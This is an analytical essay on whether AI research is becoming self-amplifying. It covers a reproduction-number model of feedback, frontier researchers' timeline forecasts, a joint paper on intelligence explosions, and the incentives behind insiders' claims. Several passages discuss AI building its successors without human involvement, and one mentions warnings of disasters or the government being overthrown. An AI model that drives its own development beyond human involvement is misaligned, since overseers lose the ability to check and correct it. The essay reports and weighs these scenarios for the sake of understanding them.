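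Lambert predicts that progress will look "more linear than exponential" in hindsight. He could be right about the ECI even if the length of tasks models can do keeps doubling. He also expected 2026 to feel like a huge step but not to start a take-off, and the public scores so far are consistent with that.

### Telling a self-amplifying loop from fast progress

A company can progress quickly because its loop amplifies itself or because it keeps buying chips and hiring people. Burtsev proposes separating the two with a reproduction number, similar to the one that epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

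R = χ × a ÷ σ

- a is how much a gain in AI's research ability could raise the productivity of later research.
- χ (chi) is the share of that potential gain that survives testing, review and training and reaches the next model.
- σ (sigma) is how much harder research becomes as capability rises.

Each gain leads to a larger one in the next development cycle if R is above 1, while its effect dies away if R is below 1. Burtsev notes that this threshold is closely related to the one Cunningham and colleagues found independently.

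For example, suppose a one-point gain in capability could make research 12% more productive, and three-quarters of that benefit reaches the next model. If the same gain also makes further progress 10% harder, R is 0.12 × 0.75 ÷ 0.10 = 0.9. If the company doubles its research budget and progresses twice as fast, R is still 0.9 in Burtsev's basic model, because the extra resources speed up the gains and the growing difficulty equally. A rival that advances half as fast but gets 90% of the benefit into its next model has an R of 1.08, so its loop amplifies itself even though its benchmark scores are rising more slowly.

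Feedback can speed up AI progress considerably even when R stays below 1. In one of Burtsev's simulations, AI reaches a hypothetical level of superintelligence after 96 years without feedback and after 74 years with feedback that is never strong enough to amplify itself. He chose these numbers to illustrate the mechanism, not to forecast dates, but the simulation shows that reaching a milestone sooner is not proof of a runaway loop.

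To estimate R, companies would need to measure its parts directly. They could give similar teams the same compute, randomly assign them an older or a newer model, and compare how much each team improves training efficiency. Repeating this with each new model would show whether a one-point gain in capability adds more to research than it used to. They could also track how many AI-assisted improvements reach the next model and how long that takes. To measure how much harder improvements become to find, they would have to keep one team's model, staff and compute fixed and see how much longer each further improvement takes.

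Data from one company might not be enough to tell whether the feedback would sustain itself. Suppose each of two companies has an R of 0.7 on its own, but improvements at either one also help the other, with a strength of 0.4. Together they have an R of 1.1, so the industry's progress would amplify itself even though neither company's would on its own. Published papers, shared software and staff who change employers all spread improvements between companies.

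Cunningham and colleagues also ask the companies for simpler figures, including how fast their training efficiency is improving and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running AI agents. Almost nothing is public about spending on agents. Because randomised trials with large amounts of compute are expensive, Cunningham and colleagues suggest starting by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

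## What frontier researchers say about how much remains

The companies have published few of the measurements that would show how strong the feedback is, so much of the public debate relies on what their researchers say about how far AI has to go. They can mean three different things by distance:

- Time: how long it will be until AI reaches a named milestone, such as building its own successor.
- Missing ideas: how many discoveries people still have to make before AI can get there.
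- Room above human level: how much better than people AI could eventually become.

People who agree that the field is "early" may expect opposite things. Some mean that today's methods are crude, so large improvements should still be easy to find and progress will be fast. Others mean that the methods lack something essential, so the goal is a long way off. AI could still have a lot of room to improve and get there quickly, while a single missing idea could take decades to find.

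### People who expect a short wait

In January 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that powerful AI could be two years away, Semafor reported. He expected AI to soon be "better than humans at essentially everything."

In September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of models. The public data don't show this. The best ECI scores had kept rising at a steady rate. METR later estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled, but relative to the company's record before October 2025, not to the spring of 2026. METR did see signs that some growth rates had risen again recently, which would fit Amodei's account.

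Amodei called this process recursive self-improvement and wrote that it was starting to happen across the industry. He didn't say when it would be complete, but he argued that slowing down could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, and that this would greatly reduce the risks. That a year or two would matter so much suggests he doesn't think those levels are decades away.

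In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November, Amodei (2026) proposed legal speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. He defines this as a model building its successor with no human involvement, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). He thinks today's models can't do this but may be able to soon. Anthropic now bars each new frontier model from research on future models for 14 days, except for safety work, and he wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. The company has also delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Decisions like these change how long it takes to reach a milestone, even if the number of missing ideas stays the same.

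Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also expects current methods to lead to recursive self-improvement. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), he wrote that internal results gave him "a strong expectation" that the present speed of progress could continue into that stage. He doesn't describe the results, so readers can't check them. If development stays on its current path, he expects the next few years to bring jumps in ability at least as large as recent ones, with systems increasingly driving their own development. He thinks keeping people involved is a harder problem than automating the research.

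In a May 2026 essay quoted in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement now inevitable?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of AI research and development without human involvement by the end of 2028 at over 60%. The Decoder reported that he gave about 30% for 2027. His milestone is a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". A system could meet it without actually building a successor, and the milestone doesn't require the successor to arrive any faster than the last model did.

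Google's leaders have been less specific. According to the newsletter post *2027*, co-founder Sergey Brin said on 14 October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill", with researchers and models working together on the next versions of those models. Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai said AI was already speeding up training and releases, and that he expected more acceleration over the next twelve months. Both describe AI speeding up work that people still take part in, and neither gives a date for a loop that runs without people.

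Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, is more cautious. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, he stood by his estimate of about a 50% chance that AI will have all human cognitive abilities by the end of the decade. He has also said that one or two breakthroughs may still be missing. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) repeats his usual claim that AI will have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution in a tenth of the time. That would mean change a hundred times as fast, but the claim doesn't cover when AI's effects will start.

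### What others think is missing

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was about a decade away. By AGI he meant a system that can do any economically valuable task at least as well as a person. He thinks language models still lack several abilities, including continual learning. A model's weights stay fixed after training, so unlike a new employee, it can use last week's lessons only if someone includes them in its input. Karpathy thinks such problems are difficult but solvable. He considers his ten-year forecast optimistic, and thinks it seems pessimistic only in comparison with the current enthusiasm.

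Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI who now runs the company Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is generalisation, or applying what one has learned to new situations. He told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people do. A model may excel in programming contests, yet introduce a second bug when a user asks it to fix one, then bring back the first when the user points out the second. Sutskever compared such a model to a student who has practised contest problems for 10,000 hours and learned little else. He expected it would take 5 to 20 years to develop a system that learns as well as a person.

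Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued in September 2025 that language models learn to predict what people would say, whereas an intelligent agent learns from what happens after it acts. Developers do reward models for correct answers during post-training, but that learning ends before release. Sutton wants systems that learn from experience continually, as animals do. He has said that anyone who understood a squirrel would be most of the way to understanding human intelligence. If he is right, we can infer little from models' success in mathematics and programming about how much remains to be done.

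Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, thinks AI needs world models, which predict how the physical world will respond to an action. A system with a good world model could compare several plans before trying any of them. He argues that AI can't learn this from text, because much of what even a cat knows about objects and movement never appears in writing. He thinks language models are the wrong route, and he left Meta at the end of 2025 to found a company that builds systems with world models.

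Karpathy, Sutskever and Sutton gave these interviews before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, so they weren't judging the models of late 2026. Clark had worried that AI might become excellent at coding without learning which experiments were worth running. According to *2027*, new results on scientific creativity and research judgement led him on 12 October this year to move his forecast for full recursive self-improvement from 2028 to 2027.

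Some of the evidence on judgement came from a benchmark called TasteVal. On its measure of experimental compute, performance had recently doubled about every 3 months. On a stricter measure, the final quality a model achieved with a fixed budget, the doubling time was 14.6 months. These rates imply yearly gains of about 16-fold and 1.8-fold, respectively. If the stricter measure better reflects research judgement, the case for Clark's new date is much weaker.

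Anthropic says it is "genuinely unclear" whether today's training methods and architectures can produce good judgement about which problems to work on. If they can't, the company thinks progress may need a new idea, such as a replacement for the Transformer. It considers such a stall unlikely, because every ability it can measure has so far improved along the same curve. That argument is weakest for abilities that are hard to measure, including most of the ones Sutskever and Sutton find missing.

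The table compares the milestones and distances that these researchers gave.

| Who | When | Milestone | Stated distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | Does any economically valuable task as well as a person | About 10 years |
| Sutskever | November 2025 | Learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years |
| Amodei | January 2026 | Powerful AI, better than people at essentially everything | Possibly 2 years |
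| Hassabis | January 2026 | Has all human cognitive abilities | About 50% by the end of the decade |
| Clark | May 2026 | Could plausibly build its own successor without people | Over 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Pachocki | September 2026 | Increasingly drives its own development | The next few years |

Amodei and Karpathy clearly disagree, because they predict similar milestones about eight years apart. Clark and Karpathy could both be right, because an AI system might be able to build its successor in 2028 and still be unable to do some ordinary jobs in 2035. That would be surprising only if self-improving systems soon learned to do everything else as well.

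### Simple methods and an unfinished science

Researchers' descriptions of their methods are the most direct evidence that they consider the field young. Pachocki calls the science of deep learning "still nascent". He writes that a model is mostly the product of repeating a simple optimisation step many times on an enormous amount of compute. OpenAI's large training runs are experiments whose results sometimes surprise the people who run them. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of how models generalise, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI.

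When engineers don't fully understand why a method works, they probably haven't found its best version. But poor understanding also makes progress unpredictable, because researchers who can't explain their successes can't be sure that the next change will work. OpenAI has also left some improvement for later. According to Pachocki, the company believes it could make its models better at mathematical research by concentrating on it, but considers self-improvement and automated safety research more urgent.

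In November, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) quoted a more optimistic passage about Claude. The passage is about "compute multipliers", or changes that achieve the same result with less compute, and includes the claim that "they stack". Ten changes that each made training 1.2 times as efficient would together make it 6.2 times as efficient if they stacked perfectly. According to the passage, Claude will eventually find such changes entirely by itself, so their number will grow faster and faster.

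Improvements don't always stack this well. In Patel and Han's experiments with small models, better data and better designs together gave only about a third of the gain that perfect stacking would have produced, apparently because some of the improvements solved the same problem.

Anthropic also thinks AI can make large gains without major new ideas. Breakthroughs such as the Transformer come years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. In *Import AI 473*, Clark openly scorns the idea that this process is running out with the subtitle "Is the wall AI is hitting in the room with us right now?" (Clark, 2026).

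But Pachocki also sees new algorithms largely as discoveries that researchers made on the way to larger scale, and he says meaningful progress in algorithms tends to accompany access to compute. This agrees with the finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Many simple improvements may remain, but researchers might need ever larger computers to find or benefit from them, which could limit a loop without new chips.

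### How much room there is above human level

Performance on single tasks shows that AI has some room to surpass people, though no one can measure how much better it could become in general. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it asks the model to speed up the code that trains a small AI system, and the faster version has to pass the same tests as the original. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. A person with several weeks might do much better, so the result doesn't show how far Mythos exceeds the best that people can do.

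People are evidence that better ways of learning exist. Sutskever points out that a teenager can learn to drive with about ten hours of practice, far less than a machine needs. He takes this as a sign that researchers are missing a principle. It is also a reason to expect a large jump if they find that principle, so it supports both meanings of "early".

Pachocki thinks AI becomes very useful or very dangerous once it surpasses enough human abilities, even if it remains worse at others. As it overtakes people in more areas, it becomes harder to say exactly how capable it is. On this view, there is no single date on which AI will reach "human level".

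### The September 2026 joint paper

On 28 September, 22 researchers jointly argued for taking an intelligence explosion seriously in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). They use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. The 22 include Pachocki, Clark, Hinton, Bengio and Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer. Pachocki, Clark and Horvitz signed in a personal capacity, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). Hinton wrote on 3 October that the idea was old but that many frontier researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon, according to 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文*.

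Chan and colleagues think AI is on track to do most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They estimate that once AI systems match human experts at about the cost of running today's models, one leading company's chips could support the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers. Frontier companies now employ thousands. These systems would then help build better successors. Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth, who made this argument for Forethought in 2025, are among the paper's 22 co-authors, so the paper partly restates their earlier work and isn't an independent finding.

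The paper accepts Cunningham and colleagues' finding that productivity gains from AI have not yet reached the threshold needed for the explosion, but it says newer systems are probably approaching it.

Chan and colleagues argue that more researchers would matter because progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers. This is good evidence that researchers are important now, but adding people may not help as much as losing them would hurt. If 90% of the staff left, many chips might sit idle for lack of anyone to plan experiments, whereas if the staff grew tenfold, most of the newcomers might have to wait for chips.

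The paper also reports that, according to some "tentative extrapolations", AI will complete research projects that take people months by itself by mid-2028. METR's results give a similar date if time horizons double every four months. Mythos had an 80% time horizon of about four hours in April 2026, which would grow to roughly 400 hours, or ten working weeks, by mid-2028. If horizons double every seven months, as they did before 2024, Mythos's four hours would grow to only about 55. The forecast covers tasks like METR's, which mostly have clear criteria for success. On ordinary work inside the companies, horizons have been much shorter.

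Chan and colleagues consider how much AI progress could speed up after full automation. They cite central estimates of r, the returns to research, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. They calculate that if r stayed that high and no other bottleneck appeared, progress would become ten times faster within about a year and a half, so a year's worth of progress at today's speed would take about five weeks.

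This depends on how much room for improvement is left. In the equation from the previous section, the pace rises in proportion to A^(λ − β), so for the pace to reach ten times its starting level, software efficiency must grow by a factor of 10^(1 ÷ (λ − β)). With β at 0.5, as in the earlier examples, that factor is about 170 if r is 1.9 and ten billion if r is 1.2. The paper may use a different β, but at the lower end of its range for r, the forecast requires a great deal of room for improvement that nobody has shown to exist.

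Chan and colleagues are open about the gaps in their evidence:

- The estimates of r rely on limited data and simplified models.
- The limited data on compute suggest that a software-only explosion is impossible if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to frontier training runs. The team finds it unclear whether they do.
- The supply of internet text is on track to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. Models can replace it with practice on tasks whose results a computer can check, but it is unclear how many fields this will work in. Biology may have to wait for slower and costlier feedback from the real world.
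- No one has good data on which research tasks will remain hard to automate, or direct evidence of how much long training runs would slow the loop.

They also think AI might become superhuman in narrow areas such as mathematics long before it does so generally. Even AI that was superhuman at everything might not speed up technology much, because people would still have to run physical experiments and build supply chains.

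LeCun took no part in the paper, according to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, but that alone doesn't show that he rejects it. Andrew Barto, who shared a Turing Award with Sutton for their work on reinforcement learning, signed it. A person could sign it and still think, like Sutton, that language models lack something essential, because most of its argument concerns what would follow if any kind of AI could do the research.

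### What they disagree about and what they only define differently

Researchers agree more about the next steps in AI progress than about what follows. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers from companies and universities in August and September 2025. Seventeen described much the same path, in which AI gets very good at coding, then handles parts of research projects under human direction, and finally runs complete research cycles. Their predictions diverged about what happens after AI becomes an autonomous developer, and the academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies.

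This disagreement is about what automated research could find. Chan and colleagues count entirely new approaches to AI among the software advances that could drive an explosion. If AI can discover such approaches, automation might supply a missing idea sooner. But AI that generalises poorly may be badly suited to working out how to fix that. The July result, in which agents failed to make progress on unpublished research questions, supports this doubt, though it involved only two papers. Pachocki seems more hopeful, since he thinks more powerful AI could help people develop a theory of generalisation.

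Other disputes are mostly about words. Joel Becker of METR told Sky News in February that AI could not yet improve itself, while Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen. But Becker also thought AI tools were "meaningfully speeding up" the people who build AI, and Amodei accepts that no model can yet build its successor alone. Models improved in the months between, but the main difference is that Amodei uses "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback that speeds up AI development, while Becker had in mind AI that does the work by itself.

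People use "intelligence explosion" just as loosely. Karpathy said in October 2025 that one had been under way for decades, because compilers, search engines and other software had long helped people write better software. None has begun by the joint paper's definition. Field and colleagues told the people they interviewed that an explosion meant "exponential growth in AI capabilities" that eventually needs no human intervention. AI has shown steady compounding for years, but almost nobody thinks it has stopped needing human intervention.

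The same is true of milestones for automated research. Field and colleagues asked about AI that can "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, a standard that Claude and GPT-6 Astra already meet. Eth's original definition required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company, which no model can do. Forecasts for these two milestones could differ by years even if the forecasters agreed about every model and trend.

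Researchers' definitions of human-level AI require different abilities. Pachocki and Sutskever both say that researchers have not solved generalisation, and Pachocki adds that current methods improve easily measured abilities faster than others. But Pachocki counts AI as transformative once it surpasses people at enough things, whereas Sutskever's standard is a system that can learn anything a person can. A model that designed and trained its successor without help, but needed a new training run to learn an unfamiliar office job, would meet Clark's definition but not Sutskever's.

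## How much weight those statements can bear

Most of the people who expect a short wait work at the companies that build frontier models. They have seen systems that nobody else has, and many of them own shares in those companies. Some of their earlier predictions can now be checked, and so can some made by outsiders, who knew less but also had less to gain.

### What insiders can see

The public scores did not show the faster progress Amodei claimed in September, but METR's later assessment, which included Anthropic's unreleased models, supported his claim at least in part. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks outsiders should have taken what Anthropic and OpenAI said about their own pace seriously without needing METR's visit.

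But one company's experience may not hold at others. Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement was starting across the industry. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), data that OpenAI released in November showed only a small increase in its models' rate of progress on a measure similar to METR's main one. OpenAI's staff do value AI, and many use tens of thousands of dollars' worth of it a day. If OpenAI's measurements are right, Anthropic's speed-up was probably not typical of the industry, and honest insiders at the two companies would have described different speeds.

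Inside knowledge is also less useful for predictions further into the future. An Anthropic employee may use a model months before the public does and may see early results for the next one. That helps with predictions about 2027 but much less with predictions about 2030, because the leading models will by then depend on methods nobody has tried and budgets nobody has approved. Employees also don't know how many ideas are still missing.

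Even their statements about the present can be hard to check. The 12-fold productivity gain in Anthropic's informal polls was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5, according to The Indian Express. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, tests the figure by working backwards from METR's doubling. If training compute grows no faster than before, software has to improve two to three times as fast for total progress to double. If labour and compute for experiments matter equally, the gain in labour has to be the square of that, or 4- to 9-fold. Faster research also uses up easy ideas faster, so she puts the gain at about tenfold. She did not work on METR's assessment or see the unredacted report.

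That is close to the 12-fold gain staff report, but the match depends on the weight Cotra gives to labour. With a weight of one-third, which is closer to labour's share of OpenAI's research budget, the gain would have to be 8- to 27-fold, even without allowing for easy ideas running out. She calls her estimate very uncertain.

### What speakers stand to gain

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November, the day Mowshowitz's *AI #195* appeared and two weeks after METR's report. KSL had reported that it could be the biggest such sale ever. A company selling shares gains if investors believe its models will soon do most intellectual work. The same belief attracts researchers and makes governments pay attention. A company would have reason to make these claims whether or not they were true, so they are weak evidence by themselves.

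Statements that go against the speaker's interests deserve more weight. Amodei's call for a slowdown seems to go against Anthropic's, since the company earns its money from better models, but a slowdown that binds everyone also protects the companies already in front, which included Anthropic. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while President Trump and Jensen Huang, then head of the chip company Nvidia, opposed it. Self-interest alone could explain the companies' support and Huang's opposition. A company that warns that its product is dangerously capable is also advertising that capability to customers.

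The steps a company takes alone are harder to explain away. Anthropic is delaying its next pretraining run for at least six weeks, and it loses that time whether or not its rivals do the same. Some safety researchers still call its position contradictory, because the company is helping to speed AI towards a threshold that many of them consider dangerous. Six weeks is also short compared with the extra year of progress that METR's estimate implies Anthropic had made since October 2025.

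Jacob Coxon and Paul Christiano have no obvious financial reason to give the warnings they have given, so they very probably mean them. Coxon, who left Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could kill everyone, has pledged to donate his equity. Christiano, an AI safety researcher on OpenAI's board, is calling for a pause. Speaking for himself, he said there was a reasonable chance of a disaster within six months that kills very large numbers of people or overthrows the government.

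Sincere people can still share a mistake. Mother Jones describes AI safety as a small world and mentions that Cotra and Christiano are married. If ten alarmed experts read the same reports and talk mostly to each other, their opinions are not ten independent judgements.

Companies can also gain by making their progress look slower. Luisa Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic has promised to make its models harder to steal and to monitor its own AI development closely by the time AI doubles the pace of that development. Anthropic therefore had a reason to say in August that it had not reached that threshold. In the week of METR's report, it said in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, according to Cotra. A prospectus creates the opposite incentive, because investors can sue a company that fails to mention a known risk. Both statements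 are consistent with a true speedup factor close to 2, so the change in tone doesn't show that research sped up between August and November.

METR has fewer such conflicts, but it has some. Mother Jones reports that no METR employee held Anthropic equity at the time, though one of the report's authors declined a job offer from the company during the project. METR has since changed its rules to require anyone in that position to withdraw. Some of its staff also have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and it depends on those companies for access. These ties matter most for the conclusions that readers can't check, such as AI's 80% share of the acceleration.

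### Predictions that have come due

| Forecast | Made in | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code within three to six months | March 2025 | Over 80% of merged code at Anthropic in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | March 2025 | Not met, but the period hasn't ended |
| *AI 2027*: a month-by-month scenario of AI taking over AI research | April 2025 | Behind in 2025; ahead on one measure by late 2026 |
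| AI Futures Project: under a 4% chance that AI speeds up progress at least 1.7-fold by November 2026 | August 2026 | METR's estimates imply about 1.7-fold |

Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by September 2025. Eight months after that date, Anthropic's stricter count was still only somewhere above 80%, though its leaders' looser estimate was 90% or more. The forecast also covered code written outside Anthropic, whose engineers probably use AI more than most. Amodei was right about the direction, but his date was too early by any strict count.

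Anthropic made the second forecast in a March 2025 submission to the White House, which said it expected powerful AI in about two years. By "powerful AI" it meant systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Ten months later, Amodei said it could be two years away. "Could be" is weaker than "expect", so this isn't quite a missed forecast, but the date moved back by almost as much time as had passed. Since the submission, AI has produced remarkable results in mathematics. But in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduces, McCandlish says METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself.

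*AI 2027* is harder to score. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, described a possible path to superintelligence by the end of 2027. When the group graded its predictions for 2025, it found that measurable progress had gone at roughly two-thirds of the scenario's pace. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that the AI-driven speed-up METR found was five months ahead of the scenario. In the same month, Naam found that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's agents can complete had grown far more slowly than the scenario predicts.

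These results are compatible because one concerns how fast Anthropic's models improve and the other concerns how well OpenAI's agents do ordinary work. The five-month lead also depends on METR's central estimate. If Anthropic's pace had risen only 1.3-fold, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2, the figure Lifland and colleagues already use for May.

### Outsiders who expected less

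The METR team is often said to have been surprised by its own result. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration. METR itself wrote, as reprinted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, that a marked acceleration at Anthropic would be surprising, which is a little more general. This wording expresses doubt but includes no number that could be checked for accuracy.

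According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt expected a speed-up of only 1.15- to 1.3-fold in 2026. METR's central estimates for total progress and for AI's contribution to it are both well above that range. Its low estimates, 1.3 for the total and about 1.2 for AI's contribution, fall within it. Greenblatt's forecast was therefore probably too low, but METR's evidence doesn't rule it out.

Other outsiders corrected themselves before METR published. Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January. A month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* on Planned Obsolescence, she called her software forecasts "much too conservative". She no longer expected agents to still fail half the time on 24-hour tasks at the end of the year. She may well be right, but METR's old tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long.

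Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reverses its writer's earlier forecast that progress would be slightly slower in 2026 than in 2025. He now expects it to be faster. He had also thought that time horizons would be about four times as long on easy-to-check software tasks as on METR's tasks, and now estimates about 20 times.

Longer forecasts have moved too. In August 2025, Greenblatt extrapolated from a 170-day doubling time and projected that models would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by around August 2029. He wasn't very confident in extending the trend that far. With a doubling every four months, starting from Mythos, models would reach that level in early 2028.

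The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, also reports that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. Even Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, writes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be the next to do so.

Insiders have tended to predict too early a date for AI doing particular kinds of work, such as writing nearly all code or matching a Nobel laureate. Outsiders have tended to expect too little, mostly by underestimating test scores and the speed of research. These errors are compatible because models can beat expectations on tests and still take longer than expected to do that work. Both patterns come from a small number of forecasts, and people are more likely to remember and grade the striking ones.

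### Why surveys give later dates

Respondents to large surveys expect human-level AI much later than most laboratory staff do. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute reported a median of 2050 among its experts. In September 2026, AI Impacts, a research group that surveys people who publish at leading AI conferences, published a median of 2042.

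The median date of 2050 assumes that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the median expert gave that an 80% chance. The chance by 2050 is therefore roughly 40%, half of 80%, so the date by which the panel considers AGI more likely than not is later than 2050. The panel's definition is also demanding. AI has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical, so an AI that could build its own successor but not try a court case would not qualify.

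The wording of a question can change researchers' forecasts by decades. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the second date should not be later than the first. The two groups were probably picturing different things, such as a laboratory demonstration and a world without jobs.

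Another problem is that the answers behind AI Impacts' 2042 figure are old. AI Impacts collected them in December 2024, 21 months before publishing them, so they show what researchers believed then. At 14 points a year, the best ECI score rose by about 25 points between collection and publication. Respondents had barely seen reasoning models and couldn't have known about Claude Mythos Preview or METR's findings.

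The samples also include different kinds of people. Many conference authors have never worked on a frontier model. Laboratory staff have seen more of these models, but people who expect AI to transform the world soon are also more likely to join a laboratory. A company's staff could therefore all expect this even if its private data gave them no reason to.

These differences don't explain the whole gap, because the two groups also disagree about how soon such AI will arrive. Lifland and colleagues define "top-expert-dominating AI" as AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, which is at least as demanding as the institute's definition. They give it a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, depending on the forecaster. The institute's experts, who answered in April and May 2026, gave AGI about the same chance by 2050. METR's report came out between the two forecasts,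 and people may take some time to agree that AGI exists, but neither can easily account for a difference of more than 20 years.

### The forecasts of November 2026

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts several times this year. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), published in April, includes forecasts of when a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because of new time horizon measurements. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the 80% time horizon required from three years to one. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months.

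In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines only slightly (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). Then METR published its findings, and within five days the whole team expected a "superhuman AI researcher" some time in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. By this they mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would choose it over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously estimated a 50% chance of this happening before 2029. Lifland moved his median from about 2030 to 2027.

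Lifland and colleagues used several methods to arrive at the new date.

| Method | When a superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research judgement in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the productivity gains that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's record of how much research it has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in how much each extra ECI point speeds up research | July or December 2027 |
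| Keep only the simulated futures that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The dates are fairly close together, but most of the methods start from data about one company, so the dates don't independently confirm each other. If METR overestimated Anthropic's acceleration, several of them would be too early. The team also published quickly and warns that its modelling may contain errors, though it doubts that these errors would change the main conclusions.

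The February date comes from a model in which a speed-up as large as METR's figures imply had less than a 4% chance, or odds of more than 24 to 1 against. Someone who trusted the model would find such a speed-up more likely than a smaller one only if METR's findings were more than 24 times as likely with the large speed-up. Given METR's wide range and heavy redactions, they might not be. Lifland and colleagues instead concluded that the model had been wrong, and they are still working out why. That is reasonable, but the model needs repair before its February date deserves much weight.

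Mowshowitz agrees that timelines should be shorter, but he puts the chance of such a system in 2027 below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He adds that small differences in how fast progress accelerates can move the date a lot. Experts who change their forecasts by three years because of one report may be responding properly to important evidence, but their earlier forecasts can't have been reliable to within three years. Their new forecasts rest on evidence that is mostly still secret.

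### What a statement about distance can establish

An insider's statement is most useful when it describes something that already exists. Amodei's claim of faster progress was about the present, so METR could compare it with records. Even before anyone checked it, the claim gave outsiders a reason not to assume that public scores showed everything. A forecast that AI will surpass people in three years also depends on guesses about missing ideas, future budgets and political decisions, which a researcher's private data does little to inform.

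A single long-range forecast is also nearly impossible to mark right or wrong. Clark put the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at just over 60%. If it hasn't happened by then, he could point out that he gave that outcome nearly a 40% chance. Forecasters can influence what happens too. If Amodei persuades governments to limit the speed of development, powerful AI may arrive later than he predicted even if he was right about the technology.

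Shorter-term forecasts would be much easier to judge. According to Mowshowitz, the records Anthropic gave METR included forecasts of how a future model would perform. If companies published such forecasts before training and the results afterwards, outsiders could find out within a year how well insiders predict their own next model's performance.
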